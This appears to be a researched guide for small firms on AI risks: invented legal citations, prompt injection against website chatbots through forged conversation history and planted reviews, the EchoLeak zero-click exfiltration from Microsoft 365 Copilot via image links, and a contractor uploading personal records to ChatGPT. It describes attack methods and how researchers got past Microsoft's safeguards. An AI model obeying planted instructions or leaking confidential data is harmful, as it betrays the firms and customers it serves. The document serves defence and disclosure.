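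Spot-checking citations works badly when errors are fairly rare. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about a hundred legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, invented 6.57 per cent of its citations. If errors at that rate occur independently, a document with ten citations has roughly an even chance of containing at least one invented case. A lawyer who checks only three of the ten will find nothing wrong about four times in five.

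### What a lookup catches

Checking that every cited case exists takes little time or money. Citation Lookup, a free tool from the American non-profit Free Law Project, finds the case a citation refers to, one citation at a time. Developers can use a related service to check a whole document against more than 18 million citations. Either would probably have exposed the invented cases in *Mata* within minutes, and an Australian database could have done the same for Dayal's four.

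Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five kinds. They also planted such errors in excerpts from American legal briefs and asked GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, to find them. The table gives the share of planted errors that GPT-5 found.

| Error | Can a simple lookup find it? | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | 100% |
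| The citation belongs to a case with another name | Yes | 97.1% |
| The page number is wrong | No | 18.2% |
| The quotation is not accurate | No | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the point | No | 84.0% |

The score for page numbers was low because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. The other results suggest that an AI tool connected to a legal database can be a useful extra check, unlike the unverified second opinion in the immigration case. But the tool missed about one in six of the real cases that did not support the point they were cited for, and a lawyer who relied on it alone would have left those citations in the filing.

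A lookup can also raise false alarms, because free databases don't contain every decision. A missing case is a reason to search further and, if nobody can find the case, to remove it from the filing. A lookup also doesn't show whether a higher court has since overturned a decision. Lawyers usually pay for a service that tracks this, though Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up. No citation check would catch that, because every case in the document may be real and correctly quoted.

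The judge in the immigration case, Gerrard, worried that the lawyer had not grasped this. The lawyer said he understood that he should have verified the citations. Gerrard answered that a lawyer must not only check that the cases are real but also read them, make sure they are still good law and work out how they apply to the client's facts. A small firm can have an assistant check that the cases exist, but the rest needs someone who knows the law and the client. In a solo practice, that is the same busy person who asked the AI for help.

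## Prompt injection in chatbots on small business websites

A chatbot on a public website accepts text from any visitor, and some visitors may want it to misbehave, though nobody tried to deceive Air Canada's chatbot or Dayal's research tool.

Suppose the bicycle shop lets customers review its helmets, and its chatbot searches the product pages, including the reviews. A rival could attempt an indirect prompt injection by posting a review that praises one helmet and then tells the chatbot to recommend another shop. When the next customer asks an ordinary question about that helmet, the review enters the chatbot's context, and the chatbot may follow the instruction.

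### Why a model can follow a stranger's instruction

The software behind a chatbot labels each part of the context with a role. The usual roles are system for the standing instructions, user for the visitor's messages, assistant for the chatbot's earlier replies, and tool for search results and other fetched material. These labels are only more text in the same stream, so although training makes the model less likely to act on an instruction labelled as a search result, nothing prevents it from doing so.

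In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models distinguish these labels. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. When text carried the tool label but sounded like a user's message, the classifier gave the tool label a probability of only 9 to 20 per cent, because the model's internal activity resembled its activity for a user's message. In a further test with 1,000 attempts to make agents give away data, about 2 per cent succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest.

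A model infers who is speaking partly from how the text sounds, which an attacker can control. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist many known attacks because they have learned to recognise them, which doesn't help much against new ones.

### The instruction hierarchy

AI developers train their models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this idea, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, tool. The developer level is for the company that builds a product on OpenAI's model, though many products put their instructions under the system label. In OpenAI's example, the developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers, so when a student begs for one, the tutor should offer a hint instead.

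Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with every possible answer and go through the roles from the top. If some of the remaining answers obey a role's instructions, keep only those. If none do, ignore that role's instructions and go on to the next. At the bicycle shop, it works like this:

1. The system prompt tells the chatbot to discuss only the shop's products and orders, which rules out everything else.
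2. A visitor asks for a reply in Spanish. Many of the remaining answers are in Spanish, so the chatbot keeps those.
3. The visitor also asks for a computer program. No remaining answer contains one, so the chatbot ignores the request.
4. A review tells the chatbot to recommend another shop. No remaining answer does that either, so the chatbot ignores the review.

Read literally, the rule has a gap, because no higher-priority instruction would forbid the chatbot from favouring the shop's most expensive helmet if the review told it to. OpenAI wants its models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but the model first has to recognise them. That can be difficult because, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out, a message is not inherently an instruction or data. For example, "Ask the staff for the smaller size" in a review is useful advice for shoppers, but it is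 phrased like a command that a chatbot might follow.

According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of trust, with labels that are fixed during training. The shop's own product description and a stranger's review can therefore reach the model under the same label, even in the same passage.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. A second model kept writing messages that conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, and a short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini still obeyed the higher one. On a fixed set of prompt injection attacks, the share it resisted rose from 44 to 100 per cent.

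They also paid 127 people to attack the model on simple tasks, such as getting it to reveal a PIN, and offered a bounty for success. The attackers could keep changing their approach and typically made dozens of attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the training, with a second model checking answers | 7.1% | 0.2% |

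The two tests used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a perfect score against a fixed list of attacks did not mean that persistent human attackers would fail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that newer models resist direct injection better. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) nevertheless calls the instruction hierarchy brittle, citing evaluations of commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

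### How this differs from SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, for almost thirty years. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. When a customer types "helmet" into a badly written search box, the website pastes the word into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

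Developers can close this vulnerability completely by using parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database treats that text only as something to look up, whatever it contains. Anyone who can read the website's code can confirm that the protection is there.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting a fix for language models like the one for SQL injection. He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. Training a model to prefer some instructions, or marking some passages as data, adds a distinction that the underlying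 technology doesn't have. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into misusing its own powers for someone else. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He thinks a firm should assume that some attacks will succeed, use ordinary software to limit what they can achieve, and probably not use a language model for any job where it can't tolerate the remaining risk. He is also wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

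The argument applies to current models, and David C says only that a full fix "may never" come. The evidence so far supports him. The extra training in *IH-Challenge* made attacks much harder, but nobody can read the model's code to confirm that the next attack will fail, as they can with a parameterised query. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and David C fears that firms adding AI to their products will repeat that history.

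### Seventeen chatbot plugins

Small businesses often get their chatbot by installing a plugin, an add-on that connects the website to a model from a company such as OpenAI. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) examined 17 of these plugins. Seven were for WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, and ten were commercial services that work on any site. The researchers left out costlier services such as Zendesk and Intercom to focus on what small businesses and organisations use.

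The researchers found the websites by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 websites in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in April 2025, though two of the plugins appear only in the later count. A trace doesn't prove that the chatbot works. The researchers visited 200 of the sites in September 2024 and got answers from 125 chatbots. Some of the others failed because the owner's OpenAI account had run out of credit.

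Kaya and colleagues did not record the size of the firms, and their list also includes universities, local governments and international airports. But only 7.5 per cent of the websites in the first count were among the million most popular, so the list probably includes many small organisations.

#### Conversations that a visitor could rewrite

A chatbot needs the conversation history to understand the latest question. Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 websites in 2024, stored this history in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new message. The plugins did not check whether anyone had changed it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier replies from the chatbot and, with seven of the eight plugins, add messages under the system label.

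A forged message undermines the instruction hierarchy because the model ranks it by its label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues more generally that correct labelling is a security requirement, since developers train models to give more influence to text under a privileged label.

The researchers tried this on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1 per cent of the chatbots revealed it. With a forged message, about 55 per cent did, whether the message carried the system label or the assistant label. At least one of the two labels worked on 219 websites.

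About three quarters of the extracted prompts closely followed a template, usually one from the plugin's supplier, and nearly all included an instruction to refuse unrelated questions. Most owners had changed little, so the supplier's default settings largely determined how well these sites were protected.

#### Reviews that the chatbot reads

Fifteen plugins could automatically collect text from the owner's website, and did not separate the owner's words from strangers' words. To avoid harming real businesses, the researchers planted nothing on live websites. Instead, they randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin and looked for existing reviews.

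Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of the shops, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about complaints in the reviews, and 13 gave details that showed they had read the reviews. That is 13 per cent of all the shops, or more than a third of those that displayed reviews. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

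Only one of the fifteen plugins passed the collected text to the model under the tool label, which is the least trusted label. Seven used the system label, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the owner's instructions. The other seven used the assistant or user label.

### Tests with and without proper labels

To measure how much these choices matter, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of such a chatbot on their own computers and filled it with a water bottle seller's product pages. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts. The weak prompt had an instruction to be a helpful sales agent, the strict one added an instruction to refuse unrelated tasks, and the third added an explicit ban on writing computer code.

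They first tested direct injection with three aims. The first two were to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and to get it to write code, which would let a stranger use the model at the shop's expense. The third was to misuse a tool that notified staff about certain topics, so that it sent a link the attacker chose to a channel that everyone in the company reads. The table shows the average success rate across the 11 models, with ten attempts per model in each case.

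| Aim, and label on the attacker's text | Weak prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt, user label | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Reveal the system prompt, assistant label | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Write code, user label | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Write code, assistant label | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse the tool, user label | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misuse the tool, assistant label | 48% | 67% | 71% |

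The system label could be tested only on OpenAI's five models, because the other companies' models don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. Under that label, the coding attack succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts with the weak prompt and 24 per cent with the explicit ban. Under the user label, it never succeeded on those five models.

A stricter prompt therefore greatly reduced unwanted coding, provided that the plugin also limited visitors to messages labelled "user". It did not protect the notification tool. When visitors' messages carried the user label, misuse of the tool depended mainly on the model. Google's models misused it in every attempt, while OpenAI's almost never did. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking does not show how the companies' current products compare.

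Strict prompts may also protect secrets less well than the table suggests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), over 80 per cent of the applications tested leaked their system prompt, and about 52 per cent of those that leaked had been instructed not to. A few of the leaked prompts contained access keys. Kaya and colleagues may have found less leakage because they deliberately used simple attacks. Either way, a system prompt should not contain anything that would cause harm if a customer read it.

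To test indirect injection, the researchers planted a comment on a product page in their copy of the shop. An ordinary customer then asked about the product, and the attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer links to it. This happened in 28 to 41 per cent of attempts when the software added the page's text to the system prompt, and in 6 to 13 per cent when it used the tool label. Within each range, the rate depended on the system prompt and on whether the software put markers around the retrieved text.

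The difference could be much larger for a single model. With the weak prompt and no markers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted comment nine times out of ten when it was in the system prompt, but only once in ten under the tool label. Some smaller, less capable models never followed it in either position. The researchers think the larger models were more vulnerable because they are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. Correct labels were not always enough, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the comment in up to eight of ten attempts even under the tool label.

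These figures are not estimates of how often an attack would work on a real shop. The researchers favoured the attacker by picking the most effective of several wordings and writing the comment so that the search would find it, but they did not try to invent stronger attacks, as a determined criminal might.

### What owners could see and what suppliers fixed

An owner would have had trouble noticing either kind of attack. None of the eight plugins with the history flaw showed forged messages in the owner's dashboard, so an owner looking into a strange promise made to a customer would find the chatbot's answer in the log but not the messages that had produced it. Only two of the fifteen plugins that collected website text showed which passages the chatbot had used. A planted review can stay in that text and affect one customer after another, while the owner sees only ordinary questions and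 odd answers. Some owners who used WordPress plugins could find more information in their account with the model's supplier, if they knew to look there.

The researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the history flaw in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and given its customers stricter prompts. The maker of the second most popular plugin left the flaw in place because "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages", but added a warning to the log. The others had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared. Based on April 2025 counts, the one fix covered about 7,600 websites and left about 5,700 exposed.

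The researchers also warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about reviews. Neither maker acted on the warning, so chatbots on those 7,600 websites could still read text written by strangers, even after the fix that protected their conversation history.

### What a penetration test would find

The unprotected conversation history is an ordinary web flaw. A penetration tester routinely alters the requests her browser sends and checks whether the server accepts them, as she did with the shop's invoice numbers. She could show the shop the altered conversation and the chatbot's reply. The plugin's maker could fix the flaw by keeping the history on the server or digitally signing each message, and the tester could then confirm that the server rejects forged messages.

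In practice she might not get that far. The ten commercial services send messages to the supplier's server, which the shop can't authorize her to attack. People also tend to look for familiar flaws. Researchers had already published more than ten security flaws in each of the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study, yet this one went unnoticed for nearly two years.

An attacker can plant instructions for a chatbot in a customer review without any part of the website malfunctioning. The shop allows customers to write reviews, the page displays them, and the chatbot plugin collects the text as its maker intended. A conventional tester would check whether a review could run code in another visitor's browser. A secure website prevents this by treating the review as plain text, but the chatbot can still read the instructions in that text.

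A penetration tester can report whether text written by strangers reaches the chatbot, if the shop asks her to check. An owner can test this without her by asking the chatbot about a complaint that appears only in a review. A correct answer means the shop is exposed to prompt injection. But it doesn't show how often the chatbot would follow a planted instruction, and estimating that takes repeated trials.

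### Exposure and actual harm

Kaya and colleagues measured how many websites an attacker could target. They did not look for customers who had lost money or shops that had lost sales, and nobody has published a count of such losses. There are a few signs of real misuse. The most popular plugin's new prompts forbid coding, and the researchers think this was probably a response to abuse that users had reported. *Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, mentions one case of "poisoning" among 28 websites, but gives no details, and the later paper doesn't repeat the claim.

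Attackers do plant instructions elsewhere on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent that can make payments is a more attractive target than a chatbot that answers product questions. For most small shops, the likely damage today is money wasted on AI usage or an embarrassing answer.

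The risk from prompt injection changes when a chatbot has tools. In David C's view, the worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April researchers had found 144 of its chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools that the owner had set up for purposes such as tracking orders.

A shop can reduce the risk cheaply by keeping reviews out of the text that its chatbot reads. Kaya and colleagues wrote a program that finds the parts of a page written by visitors, for about five cents a page. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm. They also had a model add warnings against misuse to the tool instructions, which cut the success of their attacks by 40 to 75 per cent. The conference's reviewers noted that nobody knows how well these defences would work against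 an attacker who adapts to them.

Limiting the chatbot's tools is a defence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. The shop's chatbot reads text from strangers, so it should be able to do only what the shop would let a stranger do. It can look up opening hours and stock, but it can look up an order only after ordinary software has checked that the customer is logged in and owns that order. A planted review could still make the chatbot recommend a rival's helmet, but could not make it look up another customer's address.

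## An email that made an office assistant disclose company data

The bicycle shop could keep its website chatbot away from customers' orders. An office assistant is harder to restrict because firms buy it to read confidential files and incoming mail together, and anyone who knows an employee's address can add to that mail. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a firm's data to an outsider. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

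### How the data could leave

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats for relevant material. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an email containing instructions that appear to be meant for the employee. When the employee later asks an ordinary work question, the search adds the email to Copilot's context along with the firm's documents. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the request sends those details to the attacker.

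Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack works only if she later asks Copilot a question for which its search retrieves the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, reports that she would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

To prevent this, Microsoft filtered incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and used a browser rule to limit where images could come from. The researchers got past all three safeguards. The link removal and the browser rule failed because of fairly ordinary web flaws. The failure of the instruction filter was harder to avoid, since a sentence asking a colleague to gather some figures can also work as an instruction to a model.

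The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any files the search had retrieved. Those files would be only some of what the firm has stored, but Copilot would tend to retrieve a sensitive one just when somebody was asking about it.

### Severity, repair and victims

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) in the record that Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both records describe an attack that someone could carry out over a network without an account or any action by the user. Such scores estimate how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often anyone has carried it out.

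Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that there was no evidence of criminals using the flaw. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected".

The weaker statement is easier to accept. Victims would probably not have noticed the theft, so the lack of reports from them is little evidence that no data was stolen. Microsoft's statement is better evidence, because the company could search its own server records once it knew what the attack looked like. However, outsiders can't check that statement.

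Ravia also writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting or change in staff behaviour could have prevented the attack. His employer sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is consistent with a flaw that only Microsoft could fix. A firm of ten people uses the same service as a firm of ten thousand, so it was equally exposed and also had to wait for Microsoft's fix.

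### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that such thefts become possible when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. He listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated the problem since 2023. Suppliers had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

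Suppose the bicycle shop has ten staff and an assistant connected to their mail, the shared files and the web. A stranger sends a price list with hidden instructions. When an employee then asks the assistant what the shop paid for helmets last year, all three elements are present. The owner could remove any one of them.

| Element removed | What changes | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant cannot open mailboxes or files | Searching old correspondence, contracts and invoices |
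| Untrusted text | The assistant reads only what staff have written | Summaries of customers' emails, draft replies to them, web research |
| A way out | The assistant cannot browse the web, send messages or show outside links and images | Web research, bookings and automatic replies |

Without access to private data, the assistant is little more than a public chatbot, and staff will be tempted to paste confidential text into it themselves. A less strict option is to give it access only to a few folders that contain nothing the shop would mind having leaked.

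Untrusted text is hard to keep out because most of a small shop's important mail comes from outside. When an employee saves an emailed price list to the shared folder, it looks like one of the shop's own files. Reddy and Gujral suggest a compromise in which the assistant answers from internal sources by default and uses outside material only when the user asks for it. EchoLeak would have failed against an assistant that never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

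Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page of his collected notes, that blocking the assistant from sending data out is usually the least disruptive defence. Staff can still use it to search their files, summarise their mail and draft replies, as long as a person sends the replies. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a setting of this kind, Lockdown Mode, including to small businesses that buy ChatGPT directly. It limits the network requests that could pass data to an attacker, but also limits some of ChatGPT's functions. OpenAI warns that injected instructions can still make an answer wrong. A planted email could therefore lead the assistant to give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier.

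Someone also has to find every route by which data can leave, including those a shop owner would not find by reading a settings menu. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent. The agent could email its own user without asking for approval, and those emails could contain outside images that leaked data when the user opened the message. In July he described a gap in Anthropic's Claude, which could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul used links on pages Claude had opened to extract a user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

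This attack would matter much less if models reliably ignored injected instructions, and there are signs of progress. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. Even if every attempt was an independent trial, no successes in 720 is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. The test also covered a coding agent with its own safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about an office assistant from another supplier.

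### Attacks on office assistants since EchoLeak

Aim Security's researchers now work for the networking company Cato Networks, which bought the firm in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three more zero-click flaws the team had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all three attacks started with an unread email. In one, the data left through an image, as in EchoLeak. In another, it left through a document that Copilot had created, and in the third, through code that Copilot ran in an area supposedly cut off from the network. Microsoft has fixed all three flaws, and Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

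Other researchers found more leaks that year. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes one called SearchLeak, which required the victim to click a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites might not have stopped it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that in August the security company Varonis disclosed another chain of flaws in Copilot, which Microsoft also patched on its servers.

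Other suppliers have had the same problem as Microsoft. In 2025 researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, in which an email made a research agent in ChatGPT search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computers and network might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there was no sign of a campaign against real users. Google, which sells the rival office suite Workspace, doesn't expect a final fix. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

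All of these were demonstrations by researchers. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak have no known victims, though a theft that leaves no trace at the victim's firm could easily go unreported.

There is better evidence that people other than researchers are trying such instructions on public websites. In a survey published in 2026, Google searched Common Crawl for familiar injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to promote the website's business or keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some told assistants to delete the files on a user's computer.

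Google considered most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. It did not find significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the category may have started very small. The survey counted planted instructions, whether or not any assistant followed them. It also left out most social media and could not cover private email, so it can't show how often criminals send messages like the one in EchoLeak.

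### Why the customer's own test misses these flaws

A firm can authorise a penetration tester to attack only the systems that the firm controls. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, which also hold other customers' data, so a customer may try only what Microsoft's terms allow. Usually the tester may examine the firm's own accounts and settings but may not attack the service behind them. EchoLeak combined several flaws that specialists had to find one by one. Even with permission to attack the service, a tester would have little time for that in a general test of a small firm lasting a few days.

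Even a thorough test would soon have been out of date. A tester at the shop in April 2025 would have examined an assistant with a critical flaw. By June the flaw was gone, although the shop had done nothing. Copilot later gained abilities such as creating files and running code, and the ReLeak researchers found ways to get data out through them.

Customers also learn of such flaws late. Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Faisal. Microsoft fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November, so it knew of at least one unrepaired flaw for about three and a half months. Researchers and suppliers keep quiet until a flaw is fixed because an early announcement would tell criminals what to try, so a shop that relied on Copilot in October had no way of knowing about the risk.

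### What a customer can check

File permissions are the most useful place to start, because the assistant can leak only what it can read. To check what is exposed, an employee with ordinary access can ask it for salaries, bank details, passwords and disciplinary letters. Anything it finds was already open to that employee, and an attacker could have used a planted email to extract it. The owner can then restrict access to those folders, remove sharing links that work for anybody, and delete the accounts of people who have left. These steps reduce what an attacker can take, but they don't prevent the attack.

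It helps least with the owner's account, which can usually open everything and whose email address is probably on the shop's website. The owner could keep payroll and similar files in a separate account that has no assistant.

Connected apps need a similar review. The administrator's settings normally list the apps that can read the firm's mail or files, and the owner can check which of Willison's three capabilities each one adds. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration against the customer database company Salesforce in which the malicious instructions arrived through a website form for prospective customers. When an employee asked the AI about that enquiry, it leaked other people's contact details. A shop that connects its own enquiry form to an assistant may be open to the same attack. Willison warns that a supplier can fix its own product but can't protect customers who combine tools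 from different companies, so the owner should disconnect any app that nobody uses.

Third, a customer should check the supplier's audit reports. Large suppliers often provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines their security controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The customer should find out whether the document covers the AI assistant or only the older services, which months it covers, what exceptions the auditor noted, and whether anyone tested for prompt injection. A good report is evidence that the supplier controls its employees' access to customer data and deals properly with reported flaws, but only weak evidence that the assistant will resist the next planted email.

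Suppliers also publish advisories about flaws in their services, even when the customer has nothing to install. For example, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another such flaw in May. An owner can learn from these advisories how often the assistant has had problems, and sometimes about new settings. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly responded to EchoLeak with options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. A ten-person firm can ask its supplier whether its subscription includes these options.

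## A contractor who uploaded personal records to ChatGPT

EchoLeak began with an attacker's email, but confidential data also leaves firms when somebody inside pastes it into a chatbot. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns small businesses about this by describing a contractor who put names, contact details and health records from a government programme into an AI system in early 2025. It doesn't name the organisation or the tool, but the details match a breach at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, a state agency that helps communities recover from disasters.

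### The New South Wales breach

After severe floods in 2022, the New South Wales (NSW) and federal governments set up a A$920 million programme to buy back, rebuild or strengthen damaged homes, according to Information Age's *NSW flood victims suffer data leak*. A contractor downloaded a spreadsheet about applicants from the NSW Reconstruction Authority's Salesforce system and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, which broke the state government's IT policies (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). The contractor uploaded the spreadsheet, which had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, between 12 and 15 March 2025, according to the authority's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

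The rows contained names, addresses, dates of birth and case notes. Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the agency, explained in an interview that some applicants had asked it to consider exceptional circumstances, so the notes could include their medical conditions and disabilities (Mumford, 2025, in *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files*). The file held no bank details or passport numbers.

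The agency's own IT monitoring detected the file, but working out whose data it contained took months. Clarke told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had at first handed over the wrong files. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, received formal notice on 7 July, and the public learned of the breach on 6 October, nearly seven months after the upload (Janelle Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025)). The agency first estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected, but the final count was 2,031, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

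The agency reports no evidence that a third party has seen the data or that it is publicly available. Government security staff searched the internet and the dark web for it, and Clarke considered the risk low. The search could have found a published copy of the spreadsheet, but it could not show whether anyone at OpenAI had read it or whether OpenAI had used it for training. In March 2026, a year after the upload, the NSW Reconstruction Authority's public register still listed "Ongoing" as the length of time the information was available.

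### How this applies to a small firm

The agency is much larger than an SME, but the breach took only one person with a spreadsheet and a personal account. A part-time bookkeeper at the bicycle shop could do the same by exporting the customer list and asking ChatGPT to find the late payers. The agency had a written policy, monitoring software and the money to hire forensic analysts. Few small firms have all three, and without monitoring the shop might never learn what the bookkeeper had done.

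In a similar breach, an employee of a Dutch family doctor's practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules, according to Privacy-Web's *Let op gebruik AI chatbot kan leiden tot datalekken*. Such practices are usually small organisations. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, made the case public in August 2024 without naming the practice. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the authority had also heard from a telecom company where an employee had entered a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot.

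### Where an uploaded file can go

OpenAI stores uploaded files on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A normal chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. But ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

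OpenAI also allows a limited number of its staff and contractors to see users' content when they investigate abuse, answer a support request, deal with a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used.

Owners often worry most that a model might be trained on a client's details and later repeat them to a stranger. This is possible but unlikely for a single row in a spreadsheet. Kalai and colleagues' work on how models recall birthdays suggests that a model will probably get a fact wrong if the fact appears only once in the training text. Text that appears many times is easier for a model to reproduce.

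Users can also expose a chat themselves by creating a link to it, and Information Age reports that search engines have indexed ChatGPT conversations. The publication also describes a March 2023 bug that showed some users parts of other people's chats. An attacker who steals the employee's password can read everything in the account, and the firm can't require two-step login on an account it doesn't own.

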